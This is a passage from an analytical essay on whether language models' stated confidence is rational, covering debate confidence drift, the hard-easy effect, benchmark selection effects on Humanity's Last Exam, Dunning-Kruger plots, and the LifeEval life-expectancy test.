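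Even if a model's numbers don't express beliefs, as one could object, someone who relies on a stated probability of 83% needs such predictions to be right about 83% of the time. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that rules for updating beliefs don't yet apply to many language models, partly because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them, but accepts that rules of consistency at a single moment can apply. In a debate, though, the evidence is fairly clear because the model is given the speeches.

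### Why rational confidence has no predictable drift

The rise during the debates is a fault separate from the high starting point. A rational judge can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction. If a debater at 50% knew it would be at 57% by the end, it would already have reason to say 57%.

This follows from the definition of a probability. Let s stand for anything the debater might learn from the next speech. The average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each s is, equals its current one:

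Σ P(s) × P(win given s) = Σ P(win and s) = P(win)

Suppose a debater's probability is 50% and the next speech will move it to either 70% or 30%. These two outcomes must be equally likely. If 70% were more likely, the current probability should be above 50%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The rule applies to all debaters together and does not hold for a group selected by outcome. In this example, confidence rises for 70% of eventual winners and falls for 30%, so winners end at 58% on average and losers at 42%. A study that followed only winners would find that average confidence rose by eight points, even if every debater were rational. The debate study included both sides, so the changes in their confidence should have cancelled out.

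Better information about its own speeches doesn't justify a debater's rise in confidence. It may know that it has just made a good argument, but its earlier probability should already have allowed for that chance. A more serious explanation is that the topics were unexpectedly easy. If each debater saw only its own speeches, and these went better than expected, both could rationally become more confident, like students who take an easy quiz. But the debaters also read their opponents' speeches, which should have shown them that the other side was also doing well. Once both have read the same debate, and if they share a prior, their two probabilities should total close to 100%, but in debates between different models the total averaged about 167% at the closing stage.

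When a prompt asked the models to challenge their own case, the rise was much smaller, at about 3 points. This suggests that much of the usual rise came from how the models used the evidence in the debate. For example, they may have given an opponent's arguments too little weight.

A constant upward movement is only one kind of drift. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for another by testing whether a belief's starting point predicts its next change. Their score is the slope b in the regression

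change in belief = a + b × starting belief

For a rational judge, the slope b is zero. If b is positive, high beliefs tend to move up relative to low ones, so the model's initial beliefs become more entrenched. The score can miss the drift in the debate study. If every debater's confidence rises by ten points, a is ten points but b is still zero.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so a belief that started ten points higher moved up by about 0.4 points more in one step. It averaged 0.103 on contested opinions. Small changes like these can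 add up over a long chain of reasoning.

A positive slope could mean either that the first belief was too cautious or that the later one was too extreme. On forecasting questions, the combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, so excessive caution at the start is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. On academic papers, all 18 were positive, 11 significantly so. So debate between copies doesn't always entrench a first opinion, even though it raised both sides' stated chances of winning in the other study. The two studies measured different beliefs, and a model has less reason to take its own side when judging whether a future event will happen than when judging whether it will win a debate.

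Noise in the measurements can also create a false slope. If a rater scores the first belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have moved down. This pushes the slope below zero, so it can't explain the positive slopes, but it could hide some entrenchment in the debates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses an earlier measurement of the belief to help separate real differences in the starting point from noise. It also gives a stricter version of the rule, which is that nothing an agent already knows, including evidence it has seen but not yet used, should predict the direction of its next change.

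## Why rational forecasters look overconfident on hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Researchers often decide which questions are hard by counting how many answers were wrong, and this makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident on the hard ones. When questions are sorted this way, the effect is weaker evidence than many assume that people adjust too little for difficulty.

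### A perfect forecaster on unlucky tests

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) simulates a forecaster who predicts coin tosses. Each coin's chance of landing heads is between 50% and 100%, and she can read it exactly from the coin's markings. She always guesses heads and states that chance as her confidence. Over all the simulated tests, she is perfectly calibrated. But her confidence averaged 72.7% on tests where 60% of her guesses were right, and only 77% on tests where 90% were right.

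We can reproduce these figures by hand if the coins' chances are 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%, all equally common. The coins that land heads then have an average chance of 78.9%, and those that land tails have an average of 63.3%. A test with a 60% hit rate contains 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so her average confidence on it is

0.6 × 78.9 + 0.4 × 63.3 = 72.7%

The hit rate on such a test is 15 points below the usual 75%, but her confidence drops by only 2.3 points. She lowers it because she can see that the coins are slightly worse, but she can't foresee the bad luck that causes the rest of the shortfall.

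The luck affects every level of confidence. On tests with a hit rate of H, the odds that a guess is right are

odds = stated odds × [H ÷ (1 − H)] ÷ 3

where 3 is the odds for the usual hit rate of 75%. When she states 80%, for example, the odds are 4 to 1. A hit rate of 60% halves them to 2 to 1, so only 67% of these guesses are right.

| Stated confidence | Right on all tests | Right when the hit rate is 60% | Right when the hit rate is 90% |
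|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 96% |

A researcher who saw only the unlucky tests would call her overconfident, and one who saw only the lucky tests would call her underconfident.

### Noisy reports and misleading questions

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) had earlier attributed much of the hard-easy effect to random error in the confidence that people report.

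Suppose someone's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 60% for half of her answers and 90% for the other half, but she reports the wrong figure one time in five. Of the answers she reports at 90%, a fifth are ones she privately holds at 60%, so only 84% are right. Of those she reports at 60%, 66% are right. She therefore looks overconfident when she reports high confidence and underconfident when she reports low confidence.

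If we sort the same answers by their true difficulty, we get the hard-easy effect, and luck plays no part in it. The forecaster's reported confidence averages 66% on the hard questions, where she is right 60% of the time, and 84% on the easy ones, where she is right 90% of the time.

These slips cancel out over the whole set, where her average confidence and her hit rate are both 75%. Noise can create an overall gap between the two only near the ends of the scale, where errors can go in just one direction. Dorst cites tests by Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), which suggest that reporting noise doesn't account for all the miscalibration observed in people.

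Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) attributed this apparent overconfidence to the choice of questions. Someone asked whether Seattle or San Jose has more people might pick Seattle because it is more famous. Suppose the more famous city is larger in 80% of all pairs. Someone who relies on fame should then be 80% confident. But a quiz writer who likes surprising answers, such as San Jose, may choose pairs in which the more famous city is larger only half the time. The person then looks overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though the rule and the confidence were both reasonable.

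In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) asked several dozen people misleading questions, such as whether an American football field is longer than a home-run lap. Their confidence averaged 64%, but only 44% of their answers were right. Misleading questions, unlike random noise, can create a large overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Gigerenzer's remedy was to draw questions at random from a natural domain, such as all pairs of large cities.

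### When rational people should be calibrated

Dorst's argument is more general, because it doesn't depend on how people form their opinions. To infer irrationality from a calibration gap, a researcher has to assume that the share of right answers is close to the confidence the person should rationally have, which nobody observes. Dorst expects the two to be close if two conditions hold.

He calls the first condition Deference. If we learned that the rational confidence averaged 70% across all the answers to which someone gave 80%, we should be 70% confident in each of those answers. This makes sense if the person knew everything we know about the answers.

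The second condition, Independence, is that once we know the average rational confidence, learning whether some answers were right should not change our confidence in the others.

Under these conditions, rational confidence works like the coins' chances. Suppose someone gave 80% to each of 50 answers, and we start out thinking any average rational confidence from 60% to 99% is equally likely. Dorst counts the person as substantially overconfident if the average rational confidence is below 75%, which initially has a 37.5% chance. Learning that only 70% of the answers were right raises this chance to 78%.

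Answers are not independent if they are all right or all wrong together. Imagine an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, the rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the tosses will land either all heads or all tails, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated on this test.

We shouldn't defer to a person's confidence if we know something they didn't. Suppose a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands heads only 30 times in 100 tosses. Someone who gave each toss a 60% chance of heads beforehand was rational, but we shouldn't share that confidence about those tosses after seeing the results.

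The hit rate is this kind of information, because researchers almost always know it and the person answering doesn't. If we learn that every answer was wrong, we can't expect 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence to be right. If the hit rate is only somewhat lower than expected, we should still expect fewer than 80% of them to be right, but the shortfall will be smaller.

This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose learning of a low hit rate reduces the share of answers we expect to be right by ten points, whatever the rational confidence was. We would then expect a rational person who gave the 50 answers 80% confidence to get 70% of them right. If 70% were right, the chance of substantial overconfidence falls from 37.5% to 22%.

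Dorst argues that a low hit rate is not itself evidence of irrationality. On questions with two options, the hit rate depends on which option someone prefers, whereas overconfidence concerns how strongly they prefer it. Someone who says 90% when the evidence supports 70% still picks the same option, and so gets just as many answers right.

However, miscalibration can be rational only if the hit rate is surprising. People who can see that a test is hard should already be less confident.

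### Dorst's study of 200 people

Dorst proposes comparing people with a simulated rational forecaster instead of with perfect calibration. To try this, he asked 200 US residents which city in a pair had the larger population. Each person saw 20 pairs, drawn at random from the 20 largest American cities. He called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right, and hard if fewer were.

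| Questions | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 points |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 points |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 points |

The coin calculation suggests that a perfect forecaster with a hit rate of 45.2% would average about 70% confidence, so she would also have a gap of about 25 points. With a hit rate of 92.1%, her confidence would average about 78%. The participants were therefore about 5 points more confident than she would be on the hard questions and about 7 points more confident on the easy ones.

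The participants' calibration curves, which plot the share of right answers against stated confidence, were also flatter than the rational forecaster's. She is never wrong when she states 100%, so her curve must reach 100% even on an unlucky test. The participants' flatter curves mean their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Dorst accepts that, if his model of the test is right, they fell well short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

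He got a closer match by adding random error to the forecaster's reports. The best fit had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is very large on a scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. It was also the largest value he allowed, so more noise might have fitted better. Reports with that much noise produce a flat curve whether or not the underlying confidence is rational, so the close match is weak evidence that people were rational on average.

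Luck is also unlikely to explain such a low hit rate on the hard questions. Of 8 million simulated tests, only 183 had a hit rate of 51.5% or lower, and the actual hit rate was 45.2%. Dorst concludes that Independence probably failed. The 20 cities make 190 pairs, so a single false belief about one city can lead to many wrong answers.

He therefore tried a second model, in which people's evidence is misleading by a random amount on each test. This model fitted well with half as much noise, but he points out that he chose it after seeing the data. Enough misleading evidence could also explain almost any gap, so this defence needs independent evidence that people were misinformed about these cities.

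Misinformation matters most for the overall gap of 11.8 points. Sorting the questions by results can't have created this gap, because it covers all the questions, which Dorst drew at random. So unless the participants had misleading evidence about city sizes, they were overconfident.

Dorst's benchmark also faces philosophical objections. Deference assumes that if you and I shared all our evidence, it would support the same confidence for both of us. Some philosophers think that rational people can differ in how cautious they are, so your rational confidence need not match mine. Dorst leaves open whether calibration can test rationality at all if they are right. Kahneman and Tversky, by contrast, held that probability judgments should be calibrated, which implies that a miscalibrated judge cannot be rational.

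### The hard-easy effect in language models

Michael and colleagues found the effect in language models too. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school entrance exam, where they answered 58.6% correctly. Most were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation, because the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did. Regression to the mean describes the pattern but doesn't show whether it is rational, because a model that always states 80% confidence would produce the same pattern.

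The models were also overconfident on HaluEval, which asks whether a given answer is correct. Its makers deliberately made half the answers false. A model that starts from a high probability that any given answer is true will look overconfident on this test, even if that starting point is reasonable elsewhere. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which has known probabilities, to avoid depending on the choice of questions.

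Comparing people with models on the same questions also controls for difficulty. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate on these questions but much more overconfident, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The models must have had a worse prior about their accuracy, or reported more confidence than their evidence supported.

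### Questions kept because models failed them

Dorst (2020) describes a way to make any rational person look overconfident. An experimenter takes a set of claims on which the person is calibrated, secretly removes all the true ones, and asks about the rest. The person will still be 80% confident in some of them, even though they are all false.

Some AI benchmark developers keep their tests difficult in a similar way. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts tested their questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. Short-answer questions qualified only if every model got them wrong, while multiple-choice questions qualified if no more than one model got them right. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions, which human reviewers helped reduce to a final set of 2,500. OpenAI also selected questions for SimpleQA, its 2024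 test of short factual questions, by checking them against its own models' answers.

The first eight models Phan and colleagues reported on got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the exam right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. Calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. When accuracy is close to zero, this error is close to the model's typical stated confidence.

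We can estimate how much of this error the filter could have created. Suppose a model is calibrated across all the candidate questions, and the filter keeps 19% of them, all of which the model got wrong. If the model gave every answer the same confidence, that confidence could be at most 81%, because a higher one would mean fewer than 19 mistakes in 100. Varying the confidence lowers the average on the kept questions, because less confident answers are wrong more often. For example, if the model gave 98% confidence on 50 of 100 questions and 64% on the other 50, it would make 1 mistake in the first group and 18 in the second, and its average confidence on those 19 questions would be 66%.

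About 19% of contributors' attempts at writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam stumped the models. On the exam, GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 89 points, which suggests an average confidence of close to 90%. Selecting questions that stumped the models probably can't explain such a large error by itself, unless the reviewers happened to favour questions on which GPT-4o was especially confident. But GPT-4o may have been calibrated on ordinary questions and not on the ones submitted for the exam. Contributors were competing for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that models would fail, so a prior from ordinary questions would have been much too optimistic.

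The filter also concentrates faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of candidates have a wrong key and that the filter removes 85% of the others because at least one model solves them. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 50 faulty questions and 143 sound ones survive, so about a quarter of the final test is faulty. After their audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

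Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, corrected many of the faulty questions and answers, and compared newer models' results before and after.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
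| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points, so much of its apparent overconfidence there came from faulty questions and answer keys. However, the corrections may favour the models somewhat, because Zhai and colleagues found suspicious questions partly by looking for disagreement between the models and the answer key. This method is more likely to catch a wrong key when the models answered correctly than when they made the same mistake.

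The filter also justifies less overconfidence in these newer models, because contributors hadn't tested the questions on them, although the newer models may share some weaknesses with the older ones. The questions are visibly at expert level, and the exam's low scores have been public since 2025. A model that has this information should start with a lower prior probability that its answers are correct.

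Selecting hard questions does not excuse overconfidence if the forecaster knows about the selection. The conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used were all open, so mathematicians had so far failed to settle them, and the model had that information. It settled two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50–59% chance of success, and three of the eight to which it gave 80–89%. Its estimates were therefore useful for choosing which problems to try first, but far too high.

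Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are most informative for comparing models of similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got about the same share of questions right, but Gemini's calibration error was 16 points higher before the corrections and 17 points higher after them. The filter didn't use either model, so it is unlikely to explain this difference. A single model's calibration error can't show how far its confidence is from the rational benchmark, or how well calibrated it is on ordinary questions.

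Scale AI ranks models on the exam by accuracy but also emphasises calibration error. Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model's calibration error can be unrelated to whether it makes things up. A model that gives only false answers, each with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the highest possible error.

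### The Dunning-Kruger plot

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most. Their explanation was that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it. In Dorst's illustration of the usual pattern, people at the 50th percentile (those who outperform 50% of people) place themselves at the 60th, and people at the 20th place themselves at the 50th.

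Noise alone can produce such a plot. Suppose that one in three test-takers knows their percentile exactly and the rest guess at random between 0 and 100. Skill makes no difference to who knows. The correlation between estimated and actual percentiles is then 0.33, and the average estimate is

average estimate = actual percentile ÷ 3 + 33.3

If the guessers choose between 30 and 100 instead, all the average estimates rise by ten points and the correlation is 0.39.

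| Quarter of test-takers | Actual percentile | Estimate, guesses from 0 to 100 | Estimate, guesses from 30 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 45.8 | 55.8 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| Top | 87.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

The last column matches Dorst's illustration exactly, with the 50th percentile at 60 and the 20th at 50, even though the weakest test-takers know no less about themselves than the strongest.

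Rational people can produce the same plot. If the people who don't know their percentile all say 50, which is the best estimate without any information, the averages are the same as when they guess at random between 0 and 100. We therefore can't tell rational shrinkage from random guessing by the plot's shallow slope. The separate upward shift of ten points may be a bias, though Moore and Healy showed that it could also be rational on an easy test.

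Early claims about this effect in language models rested on little data. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023) asked each model 40 questions. GPT-4 was highly confident about all 40 and got 15 wrong, which the paper compares to the Dunning-Kruger effect. But a model that is equally confident about every question will always overestimate itself most on the kinds of questions it gets wrong most often.

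*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a much larger study, gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and measured overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. Overconfidence was higher in weaker models, and generally higher for rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

Constant confidence could also produce this pattern. A model that always states 80% is overconfident by 40 points in a language where it gets 40% right, and underconfident by 10 points where it gets 90% right. Chance is a less likely cause. Even Ceylon, the language with the fewest questions, had 90, so chance would typically shift the model's accuracy there by only about 5 points.

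Rational shrinkage could explain the difference between languages if the models had no information about which ones they were worse at. But questions can reveal the language, as in the paper's example about Perl, and it's reasonable to expect lower accuracy in a rare language. A model that doesn't lower its confidence enough either has a poor prior about its own abilities or isn't using evidence it has.

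The paper's second measure of confidence doesn't help decide this. The researchers asked the models which of two questions they were more confident about, turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These ratings show only how confident a model is about one question relative to its other questions. A model that gets everything right and one that gets everything wrong could have identical ratings, and subtracting accuracy from those ratings would then make the first look underconfident and the second overconfident.

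The reported correlations are also hard to interpret. The Dunning-Kruger effect predicts that overestimation falls as performance rises, but the paper reports a positive correlation of 0.775 between the two. It calculates overestimation by subtracting the second measure of confidence from the first, which leaves out accuracy. It also reports the same correlations and p-values for the comparison between models as for the comparison between languages. The reported p-value of about 0.00000002 is correct for a correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages, but across six models it would be about 0.07.

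*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. To show that weaker models are worse at assessing their own abilities, researchers would need to test how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence can separate them well even if it is too high overall.

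## What tests with known probabilities show

When a model looks overconfident on an exam, bad luck, misleading questions or a faulty answer key may be part of the cause. Researchers can rule these out by asking questions whose answers have probabilities they can calculate, and by including in the prompt everything that makes one question harder than another. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to do both.

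### Guessing an age at death

Each of LifeEval's 808 questions gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculate the true chance from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which shows how many of 100,000 people would survive to each age at 2022 death rates.

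In the paper's sample exchange, a man has reached 25, the allowed error is 5 years, and the model guesses 78 with 35% confidence. The guess is close enough if he dies at any age from 73 to 83. Of 97,963 men alive at 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84, so the true chance is

(64,379 − 35,557) ÷ 97,963 = 29.4%

The model is therefore overconfident by 5.6 points. The same table gives the chances for the other allowed errors and the best possible guess.

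| Allowed error | Ages that count for a guess of 78 | True chance | Best guess | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77–79 | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 73–83 | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 68–88 | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 58–98 | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

A confidence of 35% would have been almost exactly right for a guess of 85. But poor guesses made little difference overall. The best possible guesses have an average 56.8% chance of being right across the test, and ten of the eleven models came within four points of that.

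### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

With an allowed error of 1 year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues measured this pattern for each model by regressing overconfidence on difficulty, which they define as 100% minus the best guess's true chance of being right. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the true chance does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

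| Model | Group | Average confidence | Average true chance | Slope | Reports that are multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 90% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 | 99% |
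| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.78 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.94 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The slope averaged 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. The correlation between confidence and the true probability averaged 0.48 for chat models and 0.94 for reasoning models.

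Michael and colleagues set the difficulty in advance and compared confidence with probabilities, so luck didn't affect these slopes. Grouping questions by their results, which made Dorst's perfect forecaster look overconfident, therefore can't explain them.

Missing outside information can't explain them either. A model may lack exact death rates, but its prompt states the allowed error. A confidence of 34% with an allowed error of 1 year implies that about a third of such people die at one of three particular ages, which is implausible even without seeing a life table. The reasoning models also had the same prompts and made only slightly better guesses, yet most of the slope disappeared in their results.

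The comparison doesn't show that reasoning alone made the difference, because the groups also differ in training, and the prompt asked every model for some written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper counts as a chat model, had about the same slope as GPT-o3. The other five chat models had an average slope of 0.84.

Some models may also have learned the life table in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 22% of answers, including 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among answers with no such evidence, the average slopes were still 0.73 and 0.20, though three of the five reasoning models had 45 or fewer such answers. The two Claude reasoning models are better evidence, because they showed almost no strong signs of exposure and still had slopes of 0.18 and 0.33.

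The table also applies 2022 death rates to every future year, so it may understate how long a man of 25 will live if medicine improves. That could justify guessing a later age at death, but hardly 34% confidence in a range of three ages.

### When a judge's own calculation is noisy

The argument so far has assumed that a judge with the relevant facts can work out what they imply. The best defence of the chat models is that their calculations are noisy. A judge that can account for this noise should treat its result as a signal and shrink it toward a prior. More reasoning would then make the result more reliable and reduce the shrinkage, which is consistent with the LifeEval slopes.

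Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, developed this idea to explain human probability judgments. They propose that people estimate a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases. With so few cases, the share in which the event happens is often too extreme, so people combine it with a general prior about probabilities. If the event happens in k of N cases, the estimate is

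estimate = (k + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

Here β sets the strength of the prior. When β is 1, all probabilities are equally likely under the prior. If someone at a fair can recall only one throw at a coconut, and it knocked the coconut down, they should then estimate a 2/3 chance of success rather than 100%.

On average, a true probability θ produces the estimate

average estimate = [N ÷ (N + 2β)] × θ + [2β ÷ (N + 2β)] × 50%

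This is the shrinkage formula with a prior mean of 50%. With five cases and all probabilities equally likely, the estimate has a typical error of 15 points, compared with 18 for the raw share. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the model to account for people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, even for events whose chances can be calculated.

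The LifeEval results partly support this defence. For a rational estimate, the correlation with the truth equals the square root of the weight on the signal. If we take one minus each model's slope as a rough measure of that weight, the expected correlations average 0.44 for chat models and 0.91 for reasoning models, close to the reported 0.48 and 0.94. On average, the chat models' confidence varied about as much as its weak correlation with the truth justified, although individual models may have shrunk too much or too little.

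But shrinkage toward a correct prior doesn't explain the overall level of their confidence. It would leave the average unchanged, however noisy the calculation, whereas the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% against a true chance of 52.8%. A pull toward 50% would have lowered the average. The averages for the easiest and hardest questions imply a pull toward about 66% across all eleven models. The models may have relied on a prior from ordinary questions, which they usually get right. If not, their reports were biased upward.

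The required noise is also very large. With β at 1, the chat models' average slope implies less than one imagined case per question, compared with about ten for the reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues also estimated a prior from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". Their estimate was weaker, with a β of 0.27, and would require even fewer cases.

A simple check would be to ask a chat model whether a man is more likely to die within 1 year of age 78 or within 20 years of it. If the model always answers correctly, it can tell which prediction is harder, so noise would not justify giving both nearly the same confidence.

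### Incoherent judgments and repeated answers

The Bayesian sampler also predicts a particular kind of inconsistency. "A or B" happens either when A happens or when B happens without A, so a coherent judge's probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

The sampler scales down each probability and then adds β ÷ (N + 2β) to get its estimate. The formula adds two of these estimates and subtracts one, so its total is β ÷ (N + 2β) on average instead of zero. With five cases (N = 5) and β = 1, the excess is 14 percentage points. The excess should be twice as large for formulas with two more plus signs than minus signs, and zero for formulas with equal numbers of each.

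Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked for the probability of each event in 24 pairs, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and of combinations of the two events. The errors followed the predicted pattern and were generally smaller in the larger models.

However, a model that answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths therefore asked each question five times, with the models choosing their words at random according to their own probabilities. The sampler predicts that answers will vary most when they average near 50%, and less near 0% and 100%. The models' answers varied this way, which rules out a fixed answer of 50%.

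This still doesn't show that the shrinkage is rational. In a rival theory, people misread some of the cases they recall, which pulls their estimates toward 50% even though they use no prior. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results fit both theories. Answers on a limited scale also have less room to vary near its ends, whatever produces them.

Repeated answers also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Asking for several estimates at once has a different problem, because the model's earlier estimates are in its context when it generates the later ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that asking for five weighted estimates in one answer did not reliably reduce error and sometimes increased it.

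More recent models are also inconsistent when they can't see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related events. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, most sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability. When the questions were asked in one conversation, this happened in only 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These results fit the idea that a model makes a fresh, noisy estimate each time, but the models may also have adjusted later answers to match earlier ones.

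### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Noise can also affect how a judge reads the strength of evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a clue about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. If the clue is right 60% of the time, the correct probability after seeing it is 60%. The researchers used 16 levels of accuracy, including clues much weaker than those in earlier experiments.

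People over-reacted to weak clues and under-reacted to strong ones, with the switch at an accuracy of about 64%. Their average response fitted

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. A clue that is right 90% of the time should lead to a probability of 90%, but the formula gives 83%. One that is right 52% of the time leads to 53%, which means that people treated it as about 1.6 times as strong as it was.

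A pull toward 50% can't explain this, because it would make people under-react to every clue. Augenblick and colleagues propose instead that people perceive a clue's strength imprecisely and shrink it toward a typical strength. In support of this, people whose perception varied more made larger errors in both directions. So the direction of the error depends on which quantity the judge shrinks, and people can misjudge a probability systematically even when they have all the information they need, as the chat models did on LifeEval.

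Language models may not share the whole pattern. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested changed its probabilities, on average, by less than Bayes' rule requires. Larger models followed the rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. The cause is unclear, but it may be partly the choice of evidence, since the models assigned much lower probability to the wording of the evidence than to the wording of the hypotheses.

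### Rounded and habitual numbers

A model may also report a less accurate number than its best estimate, for example by rounding. In LifeEval, 91% of reports from chat models and 61% from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a report by at most 2.5 points, too little to explain a 25-point gap on the hardest questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its reports and still had a slope of only 0.18.

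Repeatedly giving the same few numbers is a more serious problem. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

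Changing the scale helps to separate such habits from shrinkage because the evidence stays the same. On a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), a report of 95 means 88% of the way to certainty, so a model should change its numbers to express the same confidence. Dai and Wang found that the models' reports stayed clustered near the top of this scale. The models also still preferred round numbers on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73, and shrinkage wouldn't produce that preference.

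A scale from 0 to 20 made confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 1 means confidence captures all the information in the model's own judgment, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But in Jhang's tests with calculable answers, smaller scales increased the error.

### The same model with more reasoning

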